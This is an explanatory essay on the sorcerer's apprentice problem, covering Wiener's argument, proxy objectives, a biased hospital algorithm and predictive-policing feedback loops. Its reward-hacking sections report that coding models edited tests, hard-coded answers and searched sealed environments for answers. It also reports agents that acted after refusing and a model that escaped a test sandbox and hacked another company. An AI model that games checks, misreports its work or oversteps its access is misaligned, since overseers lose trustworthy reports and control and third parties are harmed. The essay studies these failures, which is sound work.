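# The sorcerer's apprentice problem in AI: harm from learned systems that outruns human correction

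## The story, the argument and the terms

The sorcerer's apprentice problem is an argument about machines that people set to work on a goal and then cannot correct in time. Today it mostly concerns learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards instead of from hand-written rules. A learned system works towards an objective, which is the quantity it is trained or told to maximise or minimise. If the objective is not quite what people wanted, the system can cause harm that its designers did not foresee, faster than anyone can notice, stop and repair it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the argument in 1960, with the fable of the apprentice as one of his examples. Later authors applied the fable to modern AI, including the researcher Nate Soares in a talk published in 2017 and the writer Brian Christian in a 2020 book.

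### The tale

The oldest surviving version is in Lucian's *Philopsuedes sive incredulus* (English translation 1905), a satirical Greek dialogue of the second century in which credulous old men swap tales of the supernatural. One of them, Eucrates, remembers travelling in Egypt with a magician called Pancrates. At every inn, Pancrates would dress up a broom or a pestle and speak an incantation that sent it off to draw water and buy food. Another incantation turned it back into wood. Eucrates hid and overheard the first one, which was three syllables long. The next day, while Pancrates was at the market, he tried it on the pestle and told it to fetch water. It brought him a pitcherful, but when he ordered it to stop, it went on fetching. He cut it in two with an axe, and both halves carried water. Pancrates came home, turned them back into wood and left his pupil for good. Eucrates admits to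 his listeners that he still knows how to start the magic but not how to stop it.

Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* kept the water, the axe and the master's return, but its apprentice once knew the word that stops the broom and has forgotten it. The broom runs to the river and back, fills the bath and every basin, and keeps going when he shouts at it to stand still. Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) gave the part to Mickey Mouse, who falls asleep while the broom works. *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (De Backer, 2026) points out that Disney made the catastrophe reversible, because the sorcerer parts the water with a gesture and no damage remains. Goethe's sorcerer only sends the broom back to its corner, and the house is still wet when the poem ends.

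In all of these versions, the broom carries water because the apprentice told it to, not out of malice. His orders to stop have no effect because the broom responds only to a fixed formula, which he never learned or cannot remember. He attacks the broom with an axe without understanding how it works, and the water then comes in twice as fast.

### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore step in and change its course whenever they like. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He presented the argument in a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May.

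Wiener's counterexample was a program at IBM that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and picks the move with the best total. The learning version also searched the record of past games for the weights that correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program, disputed this in a reply.

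Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He worried that the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when even sound criticism would be useless. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly to what he sees hits the wall before he can stop.

The next step in the argument, and the one later retellings most often drop, is that someone with the power to stop the machine must also know when to stop it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and the nerves that drive them may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, a working off switch is not enough if the person holding it cannot tell what the machine is doing.

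Wiener adds to the story of the apprentice that even if the charm that stops the broom were somewhere in the master's library, the boy might drown before he found it. His other example is probably better. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The factory's six months of overproduction are fast only compared with how long the owner takes to learn what is in his own warehouse. Wiener's general point is that difficulties arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is quicker.

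From this Wiener concluded that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". People can live with a slightly wrong purpose if they can stop the machine, so the danger comes from combining a wrong purpose with a machine they cannot stop. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

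Wiener drew all of this from a game-playing program, a few fables and some imagined cases. He cited no learned system that had harmed anyone, and in 1960 hardly any existed that could have.

### Training, feedback loops and agents

Later, in *God and Golem, Inc* (preface dated August 1963), Wiener defined learning in a way that still fits. He started from a system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some principle. The system learns when that principle is adjusted so that its performance improves by a given criterion of merit. Engineers now call the criterion the objective and call the adjustment training. Wiener also likened the joint work of people and machines to the old legends about magic, and saw moral traps in that work.

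In a modern learned system the principle is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. There may be six of them or hundreds of billions. Training means running the formula, scoring the result by the objective, shifting the parameters a little in the direction that improves the score, and doing this over and over. The score can come from different places. A 2021 overview of Christian's book, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, explains the main ones. In supervised learning people provide examples with the right answers attached, and the system learns to predict the answers for cases it has not met. In reinforcement learning it tries out actions and collects rewards and penalties. (Unsupervised learning, in which the system looks for patterns in data without such answers, matters less for this problem.)

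Whichever method the designers use, nobody writes the final rule. They choose the objective and the data, and training adjusts the parameters to improve the score. Wiener had already observed in 1960 that the technique leaves designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Objectives are also harder to define outside games. The rules of checkers define winning, but no rule book defines a well-policed city or a well-run hospital, so designers have to pick something they can count.

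A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or acts on. For example, a shop's software might order more of whatever sold last month. If it leaves a product off the shelves, the product cannot sell, so next month's figures show no demand for it. This seems to confirm the decision, and the software keeps leaving the product off. Wiener used "feedback" for the returning information that lets a person steady a hand or a thermostat hold a temperature. That more benign kind of feedback reduces an error, whereas the shop's loop preserves it and other loops make it grow.

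An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, without approval of each one. In their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan describe agents that hold real accounts and passwords and use them to buy things, write and install code, send email and move money. They also observe that agents often keep going when they fail, whereas ordinary software tends to crash or freeze, which limits the damage and alerts people to the problem.

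### The broom as software

Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* takes its title from researchers' name for the task of making learned systems do what people want. In the passage on the apprentice, which SuperSummary's study guide of the same name reprints, Christian predicts that people will find themselves in the boy's position more and more often. They will call up a force that is "autonomous but totally compliant", give it instructions, and then scramble to stop it from doing exactly what they asked, because the instructions were imprecise or incomplete.

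Christian meant this to cover even very simple software. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he grouped six-parameter formulas that recommend parole with language models that have 100 billion parameters, and called the work of making them do what people want "kind of the same project". When he started on the book, about half the people he told this to disagreed. Their doubt has some merit, because a six-parameter formula cannot devise a cunning strategy, and any harm it does comes from what it measures and how many people it sorts. But the problem does not depend on cunning, since Wiener's bottle factory had none either.

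Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used the same broom to make a narrower and stranger point in a talk at Google. The talk was published in April 2017 as *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* and reposted on a forum as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*. In his version, Mickey writes the broom's program himself and gives it a score *U* that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The program picks an available action, *a*, for which the expected score E[*U* | *a*] is about as high as it can find. The broom keeps fetching water even though this goal seems modest and extra buckets earn no points. Because *U* can only be 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and even a probability of 99.9 percent can still be raised. The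 cauldron might have a leak, for example, so another pail makes fullness slightly more certain. The score contains no term for a wet floor, or for anything else Mickey cares about, that would count against fetching it.

Goethe's apprentice gives an order with no end to it, which a more careful apprentice could have avoided by asking for ten pails, whereas Soares's Mickey asks for something with a natural end and still gets a flood. Soares told the science magazine Nautilus that *Fantasia* is a better illustration of AI going wrong than the murderous machines of *The Terminator*, which people tend to think of. He reasoned that the broom never rebels or acquires a will of its own, but does its task too well. The argument establishes that harm does not need malice, but it assumes a system capable enough to reason about leaks. When the interviewer asked whether the narrow AI systems of the time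 could endanger people, Soares answered "Not today".

Writers returned to the tale in late summer 2026 because AI agents had escaped from test environments and taken actions nobody had asked for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) opens with Goethe's verses and then describes those incidents. Warnings from inside the industry had also revived the debate over whether AI could escape human control, as the Associated Press reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026).

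### Four claims

Without the broom, the argument comes down to four claims about a given system.

1. The objective differs from what people meant.
2. The system's outputs take effect without a check on each one.
3. Harms follow that nobody foresaw.
4. Noticing, stopping and repairing take longer than the harm does.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, so an example that supports one may not support the rest. For example, the checkers program surprised its maker by outplaying him, but he wanted it to win at checkers, and the surprise did no harm. A system can also have a sensible objective and still be wrong about a particular case. Such an ordinary error becomes part of this problem only if something lets it take effect and stay in effect.

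The claim about foresight is the hardest to assess, because it depends on whose foresight counts. Christian's 2020 book described how crime-prediction software could form a feedback loop with the arrests that police make on its advice. A department that bought such software afterwards could still be surprised by the result, even though the risk had already been described. When someone has foreseen the harm, those who could act on the warning lack a reason to do so. De Backer argues that this is the case with advanced AI, because the companies that know the word to stop the broom have the most to lose by speaking it. If so, the tale is misleading, since Goethe's apprentice is desperate to stop the broom.

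The useful measure of time is the correction delay, which runs from the start of a harm to its end and includes the time taken to notice, understand, decide and act. A long delay does little damage if the harm builds slowly or is easy to reverse, but even minutes can be too long if a database with no copy is deleted. Repair takes further time and may continue long after the system has stopped, as it presumably would for the wet house in the poem. Christian was not hopeful about stopping systems, and expected many models to change little once they were in use.

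### Advice, default and action

Whether anybody checks the outputs depends less on the software than on how an organization uses it. Schneier and Raghavan give the example of an insurance system that is told to clear a backlog of claims and might simply deny them all. If the system only advises, it marks each claim "pay" or "deny", and a clerk reads the file and makes the decision. The clerk can then notice a run of absurd denials. The system's objective is still wrong, but the clerk can reject each bad denial before it takes effect.

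In a second office the clerk follows the advice by default. Each file opens with "deny" already filled in, the clerk has two hundred files to finish by five o'clock, and overruling the software means writing a justification. A human still formally decides every claim, as before, but the check may have almost disappeared. The way to find out is to count how often clerks disagree with the software, and how often they are right when they do, because the organisation chart looks the same either way. Crime-prediction and face-recognition programs belong with these first two offices, since an officer always patrols the street or makes the arrest.

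In a third office the system is an agent. It denies the claim, sends the letter and closes the file, and the first person to look at the decision is the customer. Harm can also build up faster without a clerk, because even one who approves everything without reading it gets through only a few hundred files a day. Schneier and Raghavan compare AI with the older powers in history that carried out people's commands, and find that the main change is in how quickly the command is carried out and "how few people have to agree" first. An insurer can go from the first office to the third without touching the model, by changing a setting or leaving the clerk's job vacant.

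## How a system comes to pursue something other than what was meant

A learned system can come to pursue the wrong goal in two ways. Its designers may have rewarded a bad objective, which the system then learned to pursue. Or the objective may have been sound, but training produced a system with a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. Choosing a better objective fixes the first problem but may do little for the second, because the system never adopted the objective it was trained on.

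### Why designers use a proxy

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Training needs a score for every attempt, and there may be millions, but what people want often shows up years later, costs a lot to measure or has no agreed unit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that ranks posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to read from their accounts, engagement quality and diversity take money and effort to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. So the designers put revenue and engagement into the objective and leave out the rest, even though they care about it too.

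Economists know the same problem from contracts, which also cannot list every circumstance. An employee usually fills the gaps in a vague contract with common sense, which a formula trained on revenue lacks.

A proxy often works well at first. Suppose a bus company splits a budget of 10 between running its buses, *a*, and maintaining them, *b*. The split is worth ln(1+*a*) + ln(1+*b*) to the town. The natural logarithm, ln, grows ever more slowly, so each extra unit of either does less good than the one before. The company's planning software has the proxy objective ln(1+*a*), because the timetable records journeys and nothing records the state of the brakes.

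| Running (*a*) | Maintenance (*b*) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.79 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

Up to an even split, the proxy and the true value rise together, and anyone who checked the software at this stage would conclude that it works. Beyond that point, moving from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 raises the proxy from 1.79 to 2.40 but cuts the true value from 3.58 to 2.40. The first unit that the software takes out of maintenance lowers the true value by only 0.03, while the last lowers it by 0.60, about twenty times as much, and adds less to the proxy than any unit before it.

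### When optimisation turns against the aim

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. More of any attribute is always better, but increasing it uses up some of a limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot (their word for any AI agent) keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until the proxy can go no higher.

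The first theorem is that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. To prove this, suppose one omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad. If the bus company had been wasting most of its money and started from 2 and 2, the initial true value would have been 2.20, and the final state, with no bus maintenance and a true value of 2.40, would still have been an improvement.

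Their second theorem gives the conditions under which loss is certain. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns like those in the bus example are typically enough to ensure this. Optimising the incomplete proxy will then push utility below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the planning software could also strip the parked buses and sell the parts, taking *b* down to −0.99, it would put 10.99 into running the others, and the true value would drop to −2.12.

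The theorem assumes a proxy that never changes, a robot strong enough to optimize it to the limit, and attributes that always compete for the same resource. Often the attributes do not compete, since a bus company that never services its buses soon has none to run, and its journeys therefore depend partly on its maintenance. Real systems also stop well short of the limit, because they are too weak to reach it or because somebody replaces them. The theorem is therefore better evidence of which way a badly specified system will push than of how much harm it will do.

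However, the protection that comes from a system being weak disappears as AI improves. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. For this reason, some researchers have studied limiting how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among such work.

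Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked what happens if the person can give the robot a new proxy, or switch it off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first interval ends. The only safe policy is then to switch it off immediately and get nothing from it. Regular updates help if the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes into the ones in the proxy. The person can then list the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, let the robot work for a while, and draw up a new list. Each round improves things as long as the robot does not change the world too much between lists. Wiener had asked in words for something close to this limit on speed.

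### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A well-documented case of a bad proxy in everyday use is software that American health systems buy to pick out patients with complex needs, who then get extra help. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study had data on 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 White. Among patients with the same risk score from the software, the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

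The software predicted health-care costs rather than illness. Costs must have looked like a sensible substitute, since sick people cost more to treat and every bill is recorded. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the software ranked them as less in need.

The software was good at its own objective. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that reused the example, notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. A hospital that checked the predictions against the bills would have found nothing wrong. The fault appears only when someone compares the scores with a measure of health, and the designers had used cost to avoid measuring health.

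Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The calculation covers who would qualify and does not show how much healthier anyone would become. It assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out.

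The remedy was to change what the software predicted, for example by replacing total cost with the number of active chronic conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. It also repeats their caution that they had studied one algorithm at one medical centre. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this class assess about 200 million Americans a year, but results from a single hospital are not enough to estimate the total harm.

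The proxy in this case was systematically off from the first day, and the software applied it to everyone. No optimiser was driving an omitted value to its minimum, as happened at the bus company.

### Reward hacking

Systems that take actions can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The classic example is an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

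The best measurements of this problem in 2025 and 2026 come from programming. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning and reward them when their programs pass a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for the program working, but a model can also pass by editing the tests, writing the expected answers into the program, or finding someone else's solution.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models used such exploits in tool-use tasks. The rates ranged from zero, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models, including R1-Zero, tried to change a task's constraints in order to succeed, especially on the harder versions. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, and V3 exploited the tasks only 0.6 percent of the time, which suggests that the training caused the higher rate.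 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the testing of language models, cautions that this comparison covers only one model family under one protocol.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it trained models and measured them before and after. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 0.03 after it had learned from worked examples, but rose to 0.17 once reinforcement learning began.

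Those models are small or, by the standards of late 2026, old. In November, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models on hard problems they had not seen, in an environment sealed so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to get the answer anyway. They began by searching the project's history for the official fix. Some then looked through the version-control system's internal storage and searched the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, and the models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

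*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives a rate over a whole set of tasks, whereas Gui's headline finding is about whether a model tried at all, on problems hard enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The rate of zero in May and the near-universal attempts in November are therefore probably neither a contradiction nor a sign of rapid decline. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling such figures and recommends reporting what researchers counted, how many runs they did, what chance the model had to see the tests, and whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole.

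### A goal that nobody rewarded

Gui closed the loophole, so the models gained nothing by hunting for the answer, and the objective in that environment cannot explain why they hunted for it. Gui attributes the behavior to a "learned shortcut" that the models acquired in earlier training environments that leaked answers.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In a hypothetical example, trainers reward an agent for reaching a coin, which is at the far right of every training level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours one over the other. If someone later puts the coin in the middle, an agent that learned to go right will run past it. The trainers cannot find this fault by checking the reward.

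The coding models are a mixed case, because the original reward could be exploited and the habit of exploiting it then persisted outside training. *Countdown-Code* found that the habit also changed form. In training, the models learned to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, they wrote the expected results of the visible tests directly into their code. Between 5 and 40 percent of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits. Because the techniques differ, the paper concludes that the models had picked up a general disposition to exploit proxies. This is stronger evidence about causes than Gui's, because Gui observed finished models and had to infer their training, but it comes from much smaller models.

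Telling a model not to reward hack helps only somewhat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), explicit prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking during the training of four models but did not prevent it.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

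Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* presents this as an industry pushing back against a critic, and Samuel worked for IBM. But he also knew more about learning machines than almost anyone. The term "machine learning" comes from his 1959 paper, *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

Samuel was literally right, and still is, that no magic is involved. A learned system's parameters follow from its code, its training data and some random numbers. Wiener's argument requires only that the people who supplied these inputs could not tell in time what the result would be. The makers of the hospital software gave it billing records and a method for predicting costs. The software produced a ranking that passed over sick Black patients, a result that was already implicit in the bills and that presumably nobody wanted. One could call this a subsidiary intention in Samuel's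 sense, but then "intention" covers results that would appal the person who is supposed to have intended them.

Samuel's phrase even fits the broom in Soares's version of the tale. The extra pail of water follows from the goal of a full cauldron under rules that Mickey wrote himself. So the flood can happen even if, as Samuel assumes, a machine has no will of its own.

Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on an older and more optimistic paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and complained that those who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981). This was a fair judgment of the first twenty years, when hardly any learned systems could hurt people. He also had a point about blame, since people chose to predict cost and are responsible for that choice, but knowing whom to blame does not help anyone notice the problem sooner.

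### Would a capable system not know better?

Wiener took from the old stories the assumption that magic carries out requests literally. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that an intelligent machine would not. His essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, published in a 2019 collection, considers an AI that has the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too dim to see what its makers meant. He argues that intelligence consists of abilities such as weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends, so these are not extras that engineers might forget to install.

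Language models support part of this objection. They are good at working out what a person means, and a crude misreading of an ordinary request is no longer the failure that most worries people. But the objection does not apply to software like the hospital algorithm, which never had an instruction to interpret. Even for a language model, the training objective is the quantity that training used to adjust the model's parameters, not a request that the model reads and might interpret as intended. A model may understand accurately what its developers wanted and still behave in whatever way scored well.

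Pinker himself argues earlier in the same essay that an intelligent machine need not seek power, because goals are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If that is right, a system can understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it.

There is now evidence of this gap in practice. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused malicious requests in writing and later scouted out the system or changed things in it. In most cases the agent had correctly judged the request unsafe. But the surrounding software did not treat the refusal as final, so the agent kept planning, often began with something harmless such as inspecting a file, and drifted from there. In the experiments on prohibitions, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found a model that could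 still identify the forbidden tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

A defender of Pinker who answers that these systems are badly built, and that engineers will fix them, concedes what Pinker denied, which is that engineers have to make a system act on the intentions it understands and can fail to do so. Perhaps engineers will fix these systems, and the models with an exploit rate of zero are encouraging.

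His other premise, that people would test first, does not always hold in organisations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it across 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not noticed, because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge the error rate across a whole population.

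Testing a system can also cause harm. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased model could hack. The company had switched off the model's safety filters to see its full ability, and had confined it to an isolated environment without internet access. The model broke out, apparently inferred that it could find the test answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and hacked into them using stolen credentials. This partly supports Pinker, since OpenAI was testing the model before releasing it, but the test harmed another company. Schneier and Raghavan observe that filtering out bad instructions would not have helped, because the instructions were fine.

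Pinker's best evidence is that accidental deaths in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. Engineers and governments achieved this by studying accidents and changing their designs. That process works when accidents happen one at a time and leave survivors with time to learn from them, so the decline is a reason for confidence only about systems that fail in this way.

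### Wording, and the genie coefficient

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still takes seriously the risk that an advanced AI will follow a poorly thought-out prompt literally, with disastrous results. He discusses it in *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026), an excerpt from the book *God AI*. The title refers to the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food.

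This attributes much of the problem to the prompt and suggests that people should word their requests more carefully. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, doubt that careful wording can ever be enough. They borrow an example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told there is some in the cells of the eggplant. No request lists all its exceptions, but people manage because the listener knows enough to make a reasonable guess or to ask.

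Schneier and Raghavan have proposed a "genie coefficient", a pun on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, that would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI agent to do and what the agent did. An agent might misread the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation when asked for coffee. It might also do what the user wanted but cause harm along the way, as when it gets someone a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers and crowding out everyone else. The measure would exclude plain mistakes, such as reporting the wrong quarter's figures, and attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent.

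The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so human judges have to apply it. The test designers would give each task an option that fits the request's wording but that a reasonable person would reject. They might also repeat the same request in situations that call for different responses. The agent would work with real tools in a walled-off copy of a real system. Some tasks would have no honest solution, so the agent could appear to succeed only by cheating.

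Schneier and Raghavan want to score misreadings and trampling separately and together, judge an agent by its worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. The score would also have to count useful work, or an agent could get a perfect result by refusing everything. They would also run the same model with different amounts of freedom to act. The ordinary code around a model sets which tools it can use and when it must check back, and the comparison would show which of those limits make a difference.

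So far this is a proposal without any scores. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and that the framing is incomplete. The first objection is partly fair, although Schneier and Raghavan mention earlier benchmarks for reward hacking and say that nothing yet ties them together. A more practical difficulty is that they demand real tools and real temptation inside a sealed copy, and the seal may fail, as it did in OpenAI's own test.

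They also hope that AI companies will compete on the coefficient, as they do on other benchmarks. If companies do, the coefficient will also become a proxy objective. It can count only the unreasonable acts that its designers thought to make possible, so a company that trains its models to score well may remove those acts but leave others untouched.

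## How a system's decisions shape the data it learns from: over-policing

Crime-prediction software learns from records that its own forecasts help to produce, whereas the bills that trained the hospital software came mostly from treatment that would have gone ahead without it. Police patrol where the software predicts crime and record what they find, and the software uses those records in its next forecast. If a forecast starts out too high for one neighbourhood, this cycle can keep it too high or raise it further.

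A discovered incident is a crime that police recorded because they were there to see it, such as a drug sale on a corner they were patrolling. A reported incident is one that a member of the public told them about, such as a burglary. Patrols directly affect the number of discovered incidents but have much less effect on the number of reported ones.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police used to spend more time in the first, so last year's records show 60 incidents there and 40 in the second. The software forecasts that 60 percent of next month's crime will happen in the first neighbourhood, and the department sends 60 percent of its patrols there. Officers find crime at the same rate in both neighbourhoods, so 60 percent of the new records also come from the first. The forecast matches the new records, so checking it against them will not reveal that only half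 of the crime happens in the first neighbourhood. That neighbourhood is over-policed, meaning it gets more police than its true share of crime would justify.

### PredPol's aftershock formula

The best-known product of this kind is PredPol. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology. Every day it marks boxes of 500 by 500 feet for officers to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of incidents in an area at time *t*:

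λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

The first term, μ, is the area's background rate. The sum adds an amount for every past incident *i*, which happened at time *tᵢ*. θ is the average number of further incidents each one triggers, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. For example, with a θ of 0.3 and an ω of 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.03 incidents a day immediately afterwards and by half as much a week later. In total it adds 0.3 of an incident. The rationale is that burglars return to the same streets and gang violence leads to retaliation.

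Each *tᵢ* comes from a police record, so unrecorded crimes add nothing to the sum. The formula therefore forecasts records, which are a proxy for crime much as cost was a proxy for illness. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac wrote of such software that "it is predicting future policing, not future crime". Past records also reflect where officers spent their time. Leaving race out of the formula does not correct for this, although PredPol's makers presented the omission as a protection against civil rights violations.

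### An urn for two neighbourhoods

Ensign and colleagues modelled the cycle with a version of the Pólya urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn starts with a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. With a probability equal to that area's crime rate, the officer discovers an incident and adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both A's share of recorded incidents and the chance that the officer patrols A next. The model's assumptions favour the police, since the officer has no prejudice and finds crime at its true rate in both areas.

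If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, with no tendency to move towards one half. That value follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. With one of each, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Two areas of Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 past incidents. If an urn started with those numbers, the first area's long-run share would usually be within about three points of 62 percent, even if the areas had identical crime rates. A large stock of old records therefore makes the initial imbalance more or less permanent.

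If the crime rates differ even slightly, every patrol eventually goes to the area with more crime. Suppose a visit to A has a 10 percent chance of turning up an incident and a visit to B has an 11 percent chance. In proportion to these rates, A should get about 48 percent of the patrols. But if the urn holds *a* red and *b* black balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is 10*a* / (10*a* + 11*b*), which is always slightly less than the current share of red balls. That share therefore tends to fall with each new ball, and it approaches zero in the limit.

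However, with rates this close, the urn would take a very long time to reach that point. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. Starting from one ball of each colour, half of all runs would need more than about 30 billion black balls before B had 90 percent of the patrols. The example proves that the method never finds the right answer, but not that a small difference in crime would soon leave a neighbourhood without police.

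The effect is quicker when the gap is wider and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of daily drug incidents in the two Oakland areas, 3.69 in the first and 2.82 in the second. They gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate how old incidents drop out of PredPol's calculation. The right share for the first area is 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 percent. Its share moved toward 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days when the model used only discovered incidents.

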